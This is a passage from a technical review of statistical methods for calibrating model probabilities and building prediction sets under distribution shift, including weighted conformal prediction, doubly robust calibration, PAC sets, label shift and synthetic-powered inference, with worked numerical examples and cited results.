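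In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for such groups in the predictions of 12 language models on four benchmarks. Their method learns which inputs have similar calibration errors, without using predefined groups, and averages the errors of neighbouring inputs. It then separates the inputs on which the model seems overconfident from those on which it seems underconfident.

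In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the worse of these two regions had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the overall figure. That region contained 41% of the test cases on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall, but they did so less reliably within the two regions and often made it worse on cases that had been well calibrated.

### Measuring whether calibration has improved

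After fitting a correction, a developer will want to check it on further labelled cases. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, tends to be too high in small samples because it averages absolute gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model's stated probabilities average 0.7 in each of ten bins, with 20 test cases per bin, the measured error will be about 0.08 by chance alone, even though the true error is zero.

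In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated a million test sets of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated model. The standard measure of calibration error, with 15 bins of equal width, consistently gave large errors. Gruber and Buettner show that this bias grows as the test set shrinks, and grows fastest for models with little true error. A good correction can therefore look less effective than it is, because the bias is greater after the correction than before.

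The bias can also lead a developer to choose the wrong method. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression on ten image classifiers. They estimated the true calibration error by fitting smooth curves to the data, and used this estimate to find the best method for each classifier. Choosing by the standard measure gave the same method for only three of the ten. Their alternative measure uses bins with equal numbers of cases, and as many bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from one bin to the next. Choosing by this measure gave the same method for seven.

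Gruber and Buettner recommend checking a correction with a proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The log loss is an example, and so is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes. A sample average of either needs no bins and has no systematic bias. For two classes, as Sun and colleagues set out, the Brier score breaks down into

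variance of Y − sharpness + miscalibration.

A correction that maps different stated probabilities to different values leaves the first two terms unchanged. Temperature scaling does this, so any change in its expected Brier score is a change in calibration. If the model assigns 0.9 to cases where the correct probability is 0.7, a perfect correction lowers their expected score from 0.25 to 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the original error of 0.2. With histogram binning, the Brier score also reflects any lost sharpness, which the expected calibration error would miss. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures for this reason.

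### Experiments with shifted data

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017 as a remedy for overconfident neural networks. At first, researchers tested such corrections mostly on data from the same population as the calibration labels. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues examined calibration on shifted data.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, provide a direct comparison of temperatures learned from matching and non-matching data. They took four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers had trained all four on human preferences, which often makes models overconfident. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science and medicine. One temperature came from a general question-answering dataset, and the other from questions of the same kind as the test, with 1,000 cases set aside for calibration.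 The table gives the expected calibration error on the test questions:

| Model | No correction | Temperature from other data | Temperature from matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The matching temperature improved all four models, and the other temperature made two of them worse. The matched tests used 2,000 questions. With that many questions and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of roughly 0.02, so the remaining error for Llama could be almost entirely due to chance.

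A correction learned from source labels sometimes carries over to the target population. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove that covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged exactly when cases with the same stated probability have the same average true probability in both populations. They try to meet this condition using unlabelled target inputs.

In their large study of image classifiers, Roschewitz and colleagues learned all the corrections from source labels. Calibration on shifted data improved when they added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the source images. After allowing for this, they found no significant differences between temperature scaling, isotonic regression and two more elaborate methods, so the choice of calibration data mattered more than the choice of method.

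Even labels from the target population can mislead if they leave out disagreement between annotators. Suppose six out of ten radiologists see pneumonia in an X-ray. If the dataset records only the majority view, a correction fitted to such labels will push the stated probability towards 100% on similar images, when 60% would better reflect expert opinion. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* tested small language and vision models on data with many annotators per case. Temperature scaling fitted to single labels left a calibration gap in all nine configurations, and the gap was about thirty times larger for language than for vision. Isotonic regression had the same problem. To avoid it, a developer would need several opinions on each target case, so the same labelling budget would cover fewer cases.

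## Reweighting labels from the training population

A developer may have thousands of labels from the source population and none from the target. If only the mix of cases has changed, the source labels still show how the model errs on each kind of case. The developer can weight these labels so that each kind's share of the total weight matches its share of the target population. Estimating the target shares requires only unlabelled inputs from the target.

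The weight for an input x is the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how many times more common that input is in the target than in the source. In the example with easy and hard cases, easy cases make up 90% of the source and 50% of the target, so their ratio is 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. The ratio for hard cases is 0.5/0.1, or 5. Suppose the developer has 1,000 source labels, 900 for easy cases and 100 for hard ones. After weighting, each group counts as 500, which matches the even split in the target. The weighted 90% threshold is about 3.85, the same half-width that a large labelled sample from the target would give.

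Under covariate shift, any quantity g that depends on the input and the answer satisfies

E_source[w(X) g(X, Y)] = E_target[g(X, Y)].

If g is 1 when the interval contains the answer and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side is coverage in the target. The developer can estimate the left-hand side from source labels. The same identity applies to corrections of stated probabilities. The developer can fit a temperature for the target by multiplying each source case's log loss by its weight.

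### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues used these weights to extend conformal prediction to covariate shift. For a new case with input x, each of the n labelled source cases receives the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)],

and the new case receives the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum. The developer computes the scores of the source cases as usual and places the new case's share at infinity, because its score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the smallest score, reach 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the threshold is the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

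Suppose we know all n + 1 cases and their answers, but not which case is the new one from the target. The proof calculates the probability that it is case i. If all the cases came from one population, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability density of the data with case i as the new one is the product of all n + 1 source densities, multiplied by w(xᵢ). The product is the same whichever case is new, so it cancels. The probability that case i is the new one is therefore w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights, which is its share of the total weight.

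The new score is thus a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the shares as probabilities, so it lies at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. This bound still holds if we replace the new score with infinity when computing the quantile. If the score was above the quantile, the quantile stays the same, and if the score was at or below the quantile, the replacement can't lower it.

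The guarantee holds for any model and any number of labels if the developer knows the likelihood ratio. Knowing a constant multiple of the ratio is enough, because the constant cancels from the shares. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the method does not guarantee in general that coverage will be at most slightly above 1 − α, because a single case can have a very large share.

The threshold now depends on the new case. With the 1,000 labels above, it is about 3.85 for an easy case and 3.92 for a hard one, whose larger weight puts more of the total at infinity. The difference matters more in small samples. If the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the interval contains every possible answer. For 90% coverage, this happens when the new case's weight is more than a ninth of the total weight of the labelled cases. For a hard case, with a weight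 of 5, a finite threshold requires labelled cases with a total weight of at least 45, which takes about 45 labels from the source, compared with nine from the target.

### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the sample behave like a smaller one. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that a weighted sample is worth:

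n_eff = (Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

For the 1,000 source labels, this is 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²), or 360. The rarer hard cases are in the source, the less the labels are worth. The table keeps the target half easy and half hard:

| Hard cases in the source | Weight of an easy case | Weight of a hard case | Effective size of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.556 | 5 | 360 |
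| 1% | 0.505 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.5005 | 500 | 4 |

The formula doesn't use the scores, so it can overstate the effective sample size. At a half-width of 3.85, nearly all the misses are hard cases, which also have the large weights. The weighted estimate of coverage is then about as noisy as an estimate from 210 target labels, rather than 360.

The formula did well on real data. In the experiment on noise from aircraft wing sections, weighting by the true ratio raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, just above the intended 90%. Coverage varied more between trials than it had without a shift. To find out why, the researchers ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, but reduced the calibration sample to the effective size. Coverage then varied almost as much as it had with weighting, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

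### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Developers rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If this classifier gives an input the probability p̂(x) of coming from the target, the estimated weight is

ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)).

Suppose the developer pools 1,000 source inputs with 1,000 target inputs. The pool contains 100 hard cases from the source and 500 from the target, so a good classifier assigns a hard case a 5/6 probability of coming from the target, and its weight is (5/6)/(1/6) = 5. If the two groups differ in size, all the weights change by the same factor, which cancels.

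Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights in the wing experiment with logistic regression and with random forests, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees. Average coverage was 91.0% with each. However, the test was favourable because there were only five inputs and the researchers had simulated a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of coming from the target, which would make its weight infinite, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 1% and 99%. Even so, the random forests produced much longer intervals in some trials.

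The task is easier when one known variable accounts for the change. Suppose two hospitals have different proportions of men and women, but within each sex, patients' other characteristics have the same distribution at both. The ratio for a patient's full record then equals the ratio for sex alone, so the target hospital would only have to share its proportion of women.

Errors in the weights cause errors in coverage. If the developer in our example estimates the ratio for hard cases as 3 instead of 5, hard cases make up 37.5% of the weighted sample instead of 50%. The half-width then falls to about 3.34, and coverage in the target population falls to 87%.

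### Doubly robust calibration

The developer can also estimate target coverage without target labels by using source labels to learn m(θ, x), the probability that a case with input x has a score of θ or less, and averaging it over the target inputs. This needs no weights, but it requires a good model of the scores. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, combine this approach with weighting so that only one of the two estimates, the weights or m, has to be right.

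Their estimate of target coverage at threshold θ is, in effect,

average over target inputs of m(θ, x) + average over source cases of w(x) × [1{s ≤ θ} − m(θ, x)],

where s is the case's score and 1{s ≤ θ} equals 1 if s is at most θ and 0 otherwise. The first average is the model's prediction. The second uses the source labels to correct it. If m is right, the differences in square brackets average zero for every kind of case, so errors in the weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the second average equals the model's error in the target and cancels it.

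For example, a half-width of 3.85 covers nearly all easy cases and 80% of hard ones. Suppose m wrongly estimates 90% coverage for hard cases, so the first average is 95%. Hard cases make up 10% of the source labels and have a weight of 5, so m's 10-point overestimate produces a correction of −5 points, which brings the estimate to the true 90%. If the developer also wrongly uses a weight of 3, the correction is only −3 points and the estimate is 92%. This error of 2 points compares with 5 points using m alone and 2.5 using the weights alone.

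The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts and fit the prediction model on the first.
2. Estimate w and m on the second part.
3. On the third part, find the smallest θ for which estimated coverage is at least 1 − α.
4. Use that θ as the threshold for every new case.

Yang and colleagues prove that any shortfall in coverage is at most of the order of the error in w times the error in m, plus a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. This guarantee is only approximate in finite samples. They also prove that no method can give an exact guarantee with intervals of finite average length unless the developer already knows either the shift or the relation between input and answer.

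They compared their method with weighted conformal prediction in 500 simulations, estimating the weights for both. On synthetic data, weighted conformal prediction gave infinite intervals more than half the time. On the data from wing sections, with labels removed according to a somewhat different rule from the one in the earlier experiment, it did so more than 90% of the time. To calculate average widths, the researchers cut off the intervals at 10 and 50:

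| Data | Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Weighted conformal | 97% | 7.41 |
| Synthetic | Doubly robust, three parts | 90% | 3.30 |
| Wing sections | Weighted conformal | 99% | 47.71 |
| Wing sections | Doubly robust, three parts | 90% | 25.79 |

The doubly robust method avoids infinite intervals partly because it uses the same threshold for every new case and reserves no share for the case itself. Its intervals were much more useful here, but a finite interval from this method doesn't show that the source contains enough similar cases.

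### PAC prediction sets by rejection sampling

The methods above control coverage on average over many possible calibration samples. A developer with a single sample may want more assurance about the threshold it produces. Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the prediction sets miss at most a share ε of target cases, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration samples would produce a threshold with 90% coverage or more.

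Park, Dobriban and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, reach this guarantee by using rejection sampling to turn the source sample into a smaller sample with the target's mix. They keep each source label with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight, and discard the rest. In our example, b is 5, so the developer keeps all 100 hard cases and each easy case with probability 1/9. About 200 of the 1,000 labels remain, about half of them hard. In general, n source labels leave n/b on average.

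The developer then chooses the threshold with the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial bound. If the true miss rate were 10%, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer misses only 3.2% of the time, but 13 or fewer 5.7% of the time. For δ = 0.05, the developer therefore needs a threshold with at most 12 misses, or 6% of the sample. The half-width will typically be about 4.7, compared with 3.85 for average coverage.

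If the weights are uncertain, the developer first computes an interval for each one. Park and colleagues compute these intervals by sorting the inputs into bins with a classifier that separates source from target, and comparing the numbers of source and target inputs in each bin. This assumes that both distributions are fairly smooth within each bin. The algorithm then takes the worst case, using the highest plausible weight for each label that the prediction sets miss and the lowest for each label they contain. If the weight intervals fail with probability at most δ_w and the binomial bound with probability at most δ_C, the whole procedure fails with probability at most δ_w + δ_C.

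They tested the method on nine shifts in images, with a limit of 10% on misses and δ of one in 100,000. In seven of the tests, they calibrated on 50,000 labelled images from a mixture of six styles, such as sketches and photographs, with 345 classes. The target was either the same mixture or one of the styles. In the other two tests, they calibrated on 20,000 ordinary photographs with 1,000 classes, and the target consisted of altered versions. Three of the results were:

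| Target | No correction | Weighted conformal | PAC with weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% missed, 13 classes per set | 11.6% missed, 19 classes | 7.8% missed, 40 classes |
| Infographics | 36.3% missed, 36 classes per set | 11.4% missed, 165 classes | 7.8% missed, 216 classes |
| Corrupted photographs | 12.7% missed, 9 classes per set | 11.1% missed, 67 classes | 6.1% missed, 36 classes |

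The PAC method kept the average miss rate below 10% in all nine tests. Weighted conformal prediction slightly exceeded 10% in five, which suggests that errors in the estimated weights had some effect. For infographics, a valid set contained well over half of the 345 classes. The classifier's top answer was wrong for 71% of these images, and reweighting cannot make up for such a poor model.

The weight intervals were essential in the last test. When the researchers treated the estimated weights as exact in rejection sampling, the sets contained all 1,000 classes. A plausible reason is that a few extreme estimates make b very large, which leaves almost no labels. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) instead estimates the ratio on half the data, applies rejection sampling to the other half, and then corrects the estimated miss rate for error in the ratio. Its PAC guarantee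 is approximate and holds for large samples.

### Avoiding the ratio when there are many inputs

An image may have thousands of pixels, and estimating a likelihood ratio over all of them is difficult. In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) learn a threshold function h(x) directly from labelled source cases and unlabelled inputs from both the source and the target, without estimating the ratio.

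Their starting point is the pinball loss, which is (1 − α)(s − h) if the score s is above the threshold h, and α(h − s) if it is below. For 90% coverage, a threshold that is too low costs nine times as much per unit as one that is too high, and the single threshold with the lowest average loss is the 90% quantile. At the minimum, a small change in the threshold function in any permitted direction g(x) leaves the average loss the same, so

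E_source[g(X) × (1{S ≤ h(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0.

If g is the likelihood ratio w, this equation means that coverage in the target is exactly 1 − α. The difficulty is to make w a permitted direction without knowing it. Joshi and colleagues add a penalty to the pinball loss and minimise

E_source[pinball loss] + λ × {E_source[β²h(X)²] − 2E_target[βh(X)]}

over both h and the number β, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, the part in braces is the mean squared distance between βh and w in the source. Expanding that square produces the term E_source[w(X)h(X)], which equals E_target[h(X)] by the identity at the start. The developer can therefore estimate the penalty from simple averages.

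With unlimited data, the method reaches the intended coverage if the threshold functions form a linear class, such as all weighted sums of a neural network's last-layer features, and that class contains the true ratio. With finite data, a small error remains. Joshi and colleagues report better results than existing methods on a dataset of crime rates and on an image-classification task. The developer no longer has to estimate the ratio at every input, but still has to assume covariate shift and that the class of functions can represent the ratio.

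### Label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends on the label instead of the input. The weight w(y) is class y's share of the target divided by its share of the source. A problem with ten classes needs only ten weights, however complicated the inputs are. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore expect label shift to be easier to handle than covariate shift.

To correct probabilities, the developer multiplies each class's stated probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1:

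p_target(y | x) = w(y) p_source(y | x) / Σₖ w(k) p_source(k | x).

In the insect example, beetles make up 50% of the forest sample but 20% of the meadow, so beetles get a weight of 0.4 and butterflies get 1.6. A 90% beetle probability becomes 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 1.6 × 0.1), or 69%, which is the correct figure for the meadow.

The formula needs probabilities that are calibrated in the source. The developer can get these by histogram binning with source labels, and then apply the formula to the frequencies in each bin. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the total error in a bin's corrected probabilities is at most the sum of two terms. The first is 2κ times the source error, where κ is the largest class weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. The second is twice the largest error in any weight, divided by the smallest nonzero weight. For the insects, κ is 4, so even with exact weights,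 which makes the second term zero, the bound allows an error eight times as large as in the source.

To build a prediction set, the developer assumes each possible class in turn is the new case's label. For each class, the developer gives the labelled source cases and the new case shares in proportion to their class weights, then includes the class if its score does not exceed the resulting threshold. The proof is the same as for covariate shift, with w(y) in place of w(x).

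The developer can estimate the class weights from the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose that in the forest, the classifier identifies 90% of beetles correctly and mistakes 10% of butterflies for beetles. Under label shift, these rates also hold in the meadow. If the classifier labels 26% of meadow insects as beetles, the true share q satisfies

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.26,

which gives q = 0.2. With more classes, the developer solves a system of equations built from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class when each class is true. The method fails if the matrix has no inverse, and is unreliable if it nearly has none. With rates of 55% and 45% instead of 90% and 10%, an error of 1 percentage point in the share of predicted beetles would change the estimate of q by 10 points.

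Podkopaev and Ramdas tested reweighting on white wines in three quality grades. They resampled the data so that the grades made up 10%, 40% and 50% of the source and 40%, 50% and 10% of the target. They used about 100 wines for calibration. Coverage closely matched the intended level with the true weights and was slightly lower with estimated weights.

They also describe a method that needs no weights. The developer sets a separate threshold for each class, using only source cases of that class. If each class has 90% coverage, average coverage will be 90% for any mix of classes. This per-class guarantee is exact in finite samples and stronger than a guarantee of average coverage. However, the prediction sets tend to be larger, and at 90% coverage the method needs at least nine labels in every class to exclude anything. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) keeps the weights, computing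 an interval for each class weight and applying rejection sampling, as with covariate shift.

Label shift can also affect numerical answers. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, gives the example of drug discovery, where the labelled compounds are mostly highly active but chemists want predictions for every compound in a library. In simulations with a known shift, coverage fell as low as 83.9% without weights and stayed at 90% with them. When the shift is unknown, the developer has to estimate a whole weight function w(y). Yi, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift*, choose a smooth function that makes the reweighted source inputs match the target inputs as closely as possible.

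Weights can also correct a full predicted distribution. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) builds the distribution from weighted calibration errors. The distribution was calibrated under covariate shift in their simulations, but they conjecture this property rather than prove it.

### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot help with cases that occur in the target but never in the source. For example, a driving model with labels only from daytime images has no night labels to reweight. The same problem can arise by chance when such cases are rare in the source. If one source case in 1,000 is hard, a random sample of 1,000 labelled cases has a 37% chance of containing no hard cases.

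In such a sample, weighted conformal prediction gives an infinite interval for a new hard case. That interval is unhelpful, but it correctly reflects the lack of relevant evidence in the labels. A common approximation for large samples, which Choi uses, leaves out the share of weight that the new case places at infinity. The half-width would then be about 1.64 for every case, and the interval would contain the answer for only 42% of hard cases. Limiting extreme weights also keeps intervals finite without adding evidence.

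More source labels can solve the problem of rare cases, but they can't correct for a change in the relation between input and answer. If errors in the target's hard cases have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 3, reweighting still gives a half-width of 3.85 when 6.41 is needed, and coverage in the target is 78%. Selecting cases for unrecorded reasons can cause the same problem.

Yang and colleagues suggest examining this risk with a sensitivity analysis. The developer specifies how strongly the relation might have changed and recalculates the threshold for each possibility. The developer cannot determine from the data which possibility is true.

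Even when one of the two standard assumptions holds, the developer has to pick the right one. Under covariate shift, an insect with a 90% probability of being a beetle in the forest would keep that probability in the meadow, while under label shift the probability would drop to 69%. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider covariate shift natural when the inputs cause the answer, and label shift natural when the answer causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Many applications mix the two causal directions. A patient's age can affect the risk of pneumonia, which causes a cough, so a model that uses both age and cough may fit neither assumption.

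## Combining a few target labels with many related ones

A developer may have only a handful of labels from the target population but thousands from a similar source, such as another hospital, last year's customers or a program that generates examples. Calibrating on the target labels gives a valid guarantee, but the resulting prediction sets are often wide and vary greatly from one sample to the next. The related labels give a stable threshold, but it may be wrong for the target population.

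*Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the instability with ten target labels and a desired coverage of 90%. The threshold is then the highest of the ten scores. Coverage averages 91% over many such samples but falls below 80% in about 11% of them.

### Why simple pooling loses the guarantee

The simplest way to combine the labels is to pool them in one calibration sample. Min, Peng and Zou (2026) warn in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* that this can severely damage coverage. The conformal guarantee requires the new case's score to be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. This holds when the calibration scores come from the target population, but not when most of them come from elsewhere.

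In the example with easy and hard cases, a half-width set on source labels covers 71% of the target. Adding 19 target labels to 1,000 source labels raises the share of hard cases in the calibration sample only from 10% to about 11%. The pooled half-width is stable but still far too small, rising only from 1.93 to about 1.96 and covering 72% of the target.

### Synthetic-powered predictive inference

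In *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues (2025) use the related data to choose the threshold, but only within limits set by the target labels. They call the related cases synthetic, even when these are real cases from another population. The method needs no assumption about how the synthetic and target cases are related.

Let n be the number of target labels and N the number of synthetic ones. The procedure has four steps:

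1. Compute the nonconformity scores of all the labelled cases. Find the synthetic threshold, which is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest synthetic score.
2. For each rank r from 1 to n + 1, work out a window of synthetic ranks. If the two kinds of score had the same distribution, the r-th smallest of the n + 1 target scores, including the new case's, would fall in this window with probability at least 1 − β. The developer chooses β.
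3. For each possible answer to the new case, find the rank of its score among the target scores. Map the score to the largest synthetic score in that rank's window that does not exceed it. If the score lies outside the window, map it to the nearer end.
4. Include the answer if the mapped score is no higher than the synthetic threshold.

The windows in step 2 depend only on n, N and β. If the distributions are the same, the probability that exactly k − 1 synthetic scores lie below the r-th target score is

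p(k) = (k + r − 2 choose r − 1) × (N + n − k − r + 2 choose n − r + 1) / (N + n + 1 choose n + 1).

The window leaves out at most β/2 of this probability at each end. With 15 target labels, 1,000 synthetic ones and β = 0.4, the last four windows are as follows, to the nearest five ranks:

| Rank among the 16 target scores | Window of synthetic ranks |
|---|---|
| 13th | 680 to 855 |
| 14th | 750 to 905 |
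| 15th | 825 to 950 |
| 16th | 905 to 985 |

For 90% coverage, the synthetic threshold is the 901st smallest synthetic score. An answer whose score ranks 13th or lower always maps to a score below the threshold, so the set includes it, while an answer that ranks 16th always maps to a score above it, so the set excludes it. If an answer ranks 14th or 15th, the decision depends on the score itself.

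The whole procedure therefore reduces to a short formula:

threshold = max{min{Q, S₍ᵤ₎}, S₍ₗ₎}.

Q is the synthetic score one place above the synthetic threshold, and S₍ₗ₎ and S₍ᵤ₎ are the l-th and u-th smallest target scores. The rank l is the highest rank whose window ends at or below the synthetic threshold, and u is the highest rank whose window starts at or below it. In this example l is 13 and u is 15, so the method uses the 902nd synthetic score but limits it to the range between the 13th and 15th target scores.

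Suppose the developer from the house-price example has looked up only 15 sales in the target city, and the three largest errors are $34,000, $47,000 and $70,000. Ordinary conformal prediction at 90% uses the 15th smallest error, so the margin is $70,000. The developer also has 1,000 sales from a neighbouring city, where the 902nd smallest error is $45,000. Because this lies between $34,000 and $70,000, it becomes the new margin. A neighbouring-city figure of $20,000 would have given a margin of $34,000, and a figure of $200,000 would have given a margin of $70,000.

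### The two guarantees

The first theorem covers synthetic data that resemble the target. It puts coverage between

1 − α − β − ε and 1 − α + β + ε + 1/(N + 1),

where ε measures how far apart the two score distributions are. For each rank, Bashari and colleagues compare the distribution of the r-th smallest of n + 1 target scores with that of the r-th smallest of n + 1 synthetic ones. They take the largest difference in the probability of any event, and ε is the average of these differences over all ranks. It is zero if the distributions are the same.

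With β = 0.4, this bound guarantees only 50% coverage, even when the distributions match perfectly. But we can calculate that coverage averages 89.4% with 15 target labels and a very large matching synthetic sample. Its standard deviation between calibration samples is about 4 percentage points, compared with 6 for ordinary conformal prediction. The method keeps the synthetic threshold in 61% of samples and uses the target scores to override it in the rest.

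The second theorem holds for any synthetic data. The new case's score is equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks. If its rank is 13 or lower, it is no higher than the 13th target score, and the threshold never falls below that score. Coverage is therefore at least 13/16, or 81.25%. A score that ranks 16th is above the 15th target score and always above the threshold, so coverage is at most 15/16, or 93.75%. Like the ordinary guarantee, these limits apply to coverage averaged over calibration samples.

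The limits hold even if the developer uses the target labels to choose which synthetic cases to keep, as long as the developer decides in advance how many to keep. A developer with related data from 100 places can therefore select the 20 whose scores look most like the target's without setting aside any target labels.

This method can't make the sets smaller while keeping the full 90% guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction already uses the lowest target rank that guarantees the intended coverage. Related data can shrink the sets only by moving the threshold below that rank, which lowers the guaranteed minimum. With 15 labels, the next rank down guarantees only 14/16, or 87.5%.

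The method is most useful when the target sample is too small for ordinary conformal prediction to exclude any answer. With 15 labels and a 95% coverage target, the ordinary threshold is infinite. The method instead uses the synthetic threshold, which is finite, and raises it to the highest score in the target sample if it is lower, so coverage is at least 93.75%. The method's limits on the threshold can become useless in very small samples. With five or ten labels, a 98% coverage target and β = 0.4, the method includes every answer.

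### Experiments with 15 target labels

Bashari and colleagues tested the method on photographs from 30 classes, using a general image classifier that had not been trained on that collection. They wanted 95% coverage within each class. Each class had 15 real labelled photographs and 1,000 images from the generator Stable Diffusion. The real photographs alone gave sets containing all 30 classes. These are some of the other results, averaged over 100 trials:

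| Class | Generated images only | Generated and real images |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 95.2% coverage, 3.9 classes per set | 96.8% coverage, 5.8 classes per set |
| Rock beauty (a fish) | 68.5%, 3.5 classes | 94.2%, 5.5 classes |
| Siberian husky | 56.7%, 2.3 classes | 94.1%, 4.2 classes |
| Admiral (a butterfly) | 0.6%, 3.6 classes | 93.6%, 5.8 classes |

The generated admirals were almost useless for calibration, yet 15 real photographs were enough to bring coverage close to the target.

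The results were less reassuring at the 90% level, where the guaranteed minimum is 81.25%. For lighters, which the generator imitated well, the combined method covered 89.6% with 3.9 classes per set, while real photographs alone covered 94.2% with 5.4. For huskies, the combined method covered only 80.4%, which is within sampling error of the guaranteed minimum. That is about twice as many misses as a developer relying on the nominal 90% would expect.

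In another test, the related data were 15 real photographs from each of 100 other classes. For huskies at the 98% level, using all 100 classes gave 99.3% coverage with 6.3 classes per set. Using only the 20 classes with the most similar scores gave 98.8% coverage with 5.2 classes per set.

The researchers also predicted people's healthcare use from an American survey. They trained the model on one survey panel, then took 1,000 people per age group from the next panel as related data and 15 per age group from the panel after that as the target sample. The panels were similar, so even the related data alone gave coverage close to the intended 90%. The combined method also came close to 90%, and its coverage varied less than when they used the target labels alone. This test supports the method's value when populations change slowly, but provides little evidence about larger changes.

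### Adjusting a source correction for label shift

Target labels go further if the developer knows what kind of change has occurred. Sun and colleagues assume label shift, in which only the class frequencies change. For two classes, their method has two stages:

1. Use the source labels to fit a histogram-binning correction, which turns each stated probability into a source frequency.
2. Count the classes in both samples to estimate the class weights, and apply the earlier label-shift formula to the source frequency.

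In the insect example, a developer who labels 100 meadow insects and finds 20 beetles gets the correct 69% for insects with a forest frequency of 90%. By chance, the sample might contain 24 beetles, which would give 74%. If the developer divided the 100 labels into five bins, each frequency would be estimated from only 20 insects, and errors of 10 points would be common.

The second stage estimates only one quantity from the target labels, the share of positives. The squared error of an estimated share falls as 1/n, where n is the number of target labels. A binning correction fitted to the target alone has to estimate a whole curve, so its mean squared error, or risk, falls only as n^(−2/3), as explained earlier. To bring the risk down to ε, the developer needs on the order of ε^(−3/2) target labels with binning alone, but only ε^(−1) with the two-stage method. For a typical error of one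 percentage point, ε is 0.0001. Leaving out constants, binning alone then needs a million target labels and the two-stage method needs 10,000.

The faster rate requires enough source labels to make the first stage accurate, because error from that stage carries over to the target. The bound on this error also grows as the source and target class shares differ more. The theorem relies on the same conditions as the earlier theorem for binning.

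Sun and colleagues tested the method in the simulation mentioned earlier, with 100 target labels and 10% of target cases positive. The developer also had 1,000 source labels, from a population in which half of the cases were positive:

| Correction | Risk | Typical error in a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Binning with target labels only | 0.051 | 0.23 |
| Class weights only | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| Binning with source labels only | 0.019 | 0.14 |
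| Both stages | 0.0034 | 0.06 |

The simulation satisfied the label-shift assumption exactly. If the change had been a covariate shift instead, the second stage would have made correct probabilities wrong. More target labels would not have prevented this, because the method uses them only to count classes. Sun and colleagues also point out that methods using only unlabelled target inputs achieve the same ε^(−1) rate under label shift.

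### Posterior drift

Sometimes the probability of an answer changes for every input, but the order of the inputs does not. Smokers may have a higher risk of a disease than non-smokers in two countries, although both groups have a lower risk in the second. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, study this situation. They assume that for each class j,

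P_source(Y = j | x) = φⱼ(P_target(Y = j | x)),

where φⱼ is an unknown increasing function. The mix of inputs may change as well. A model trained on source labels then still ranks target inputs correctly for each class, so its probabilities make good scores, and the developer only has to find new cut-offs.

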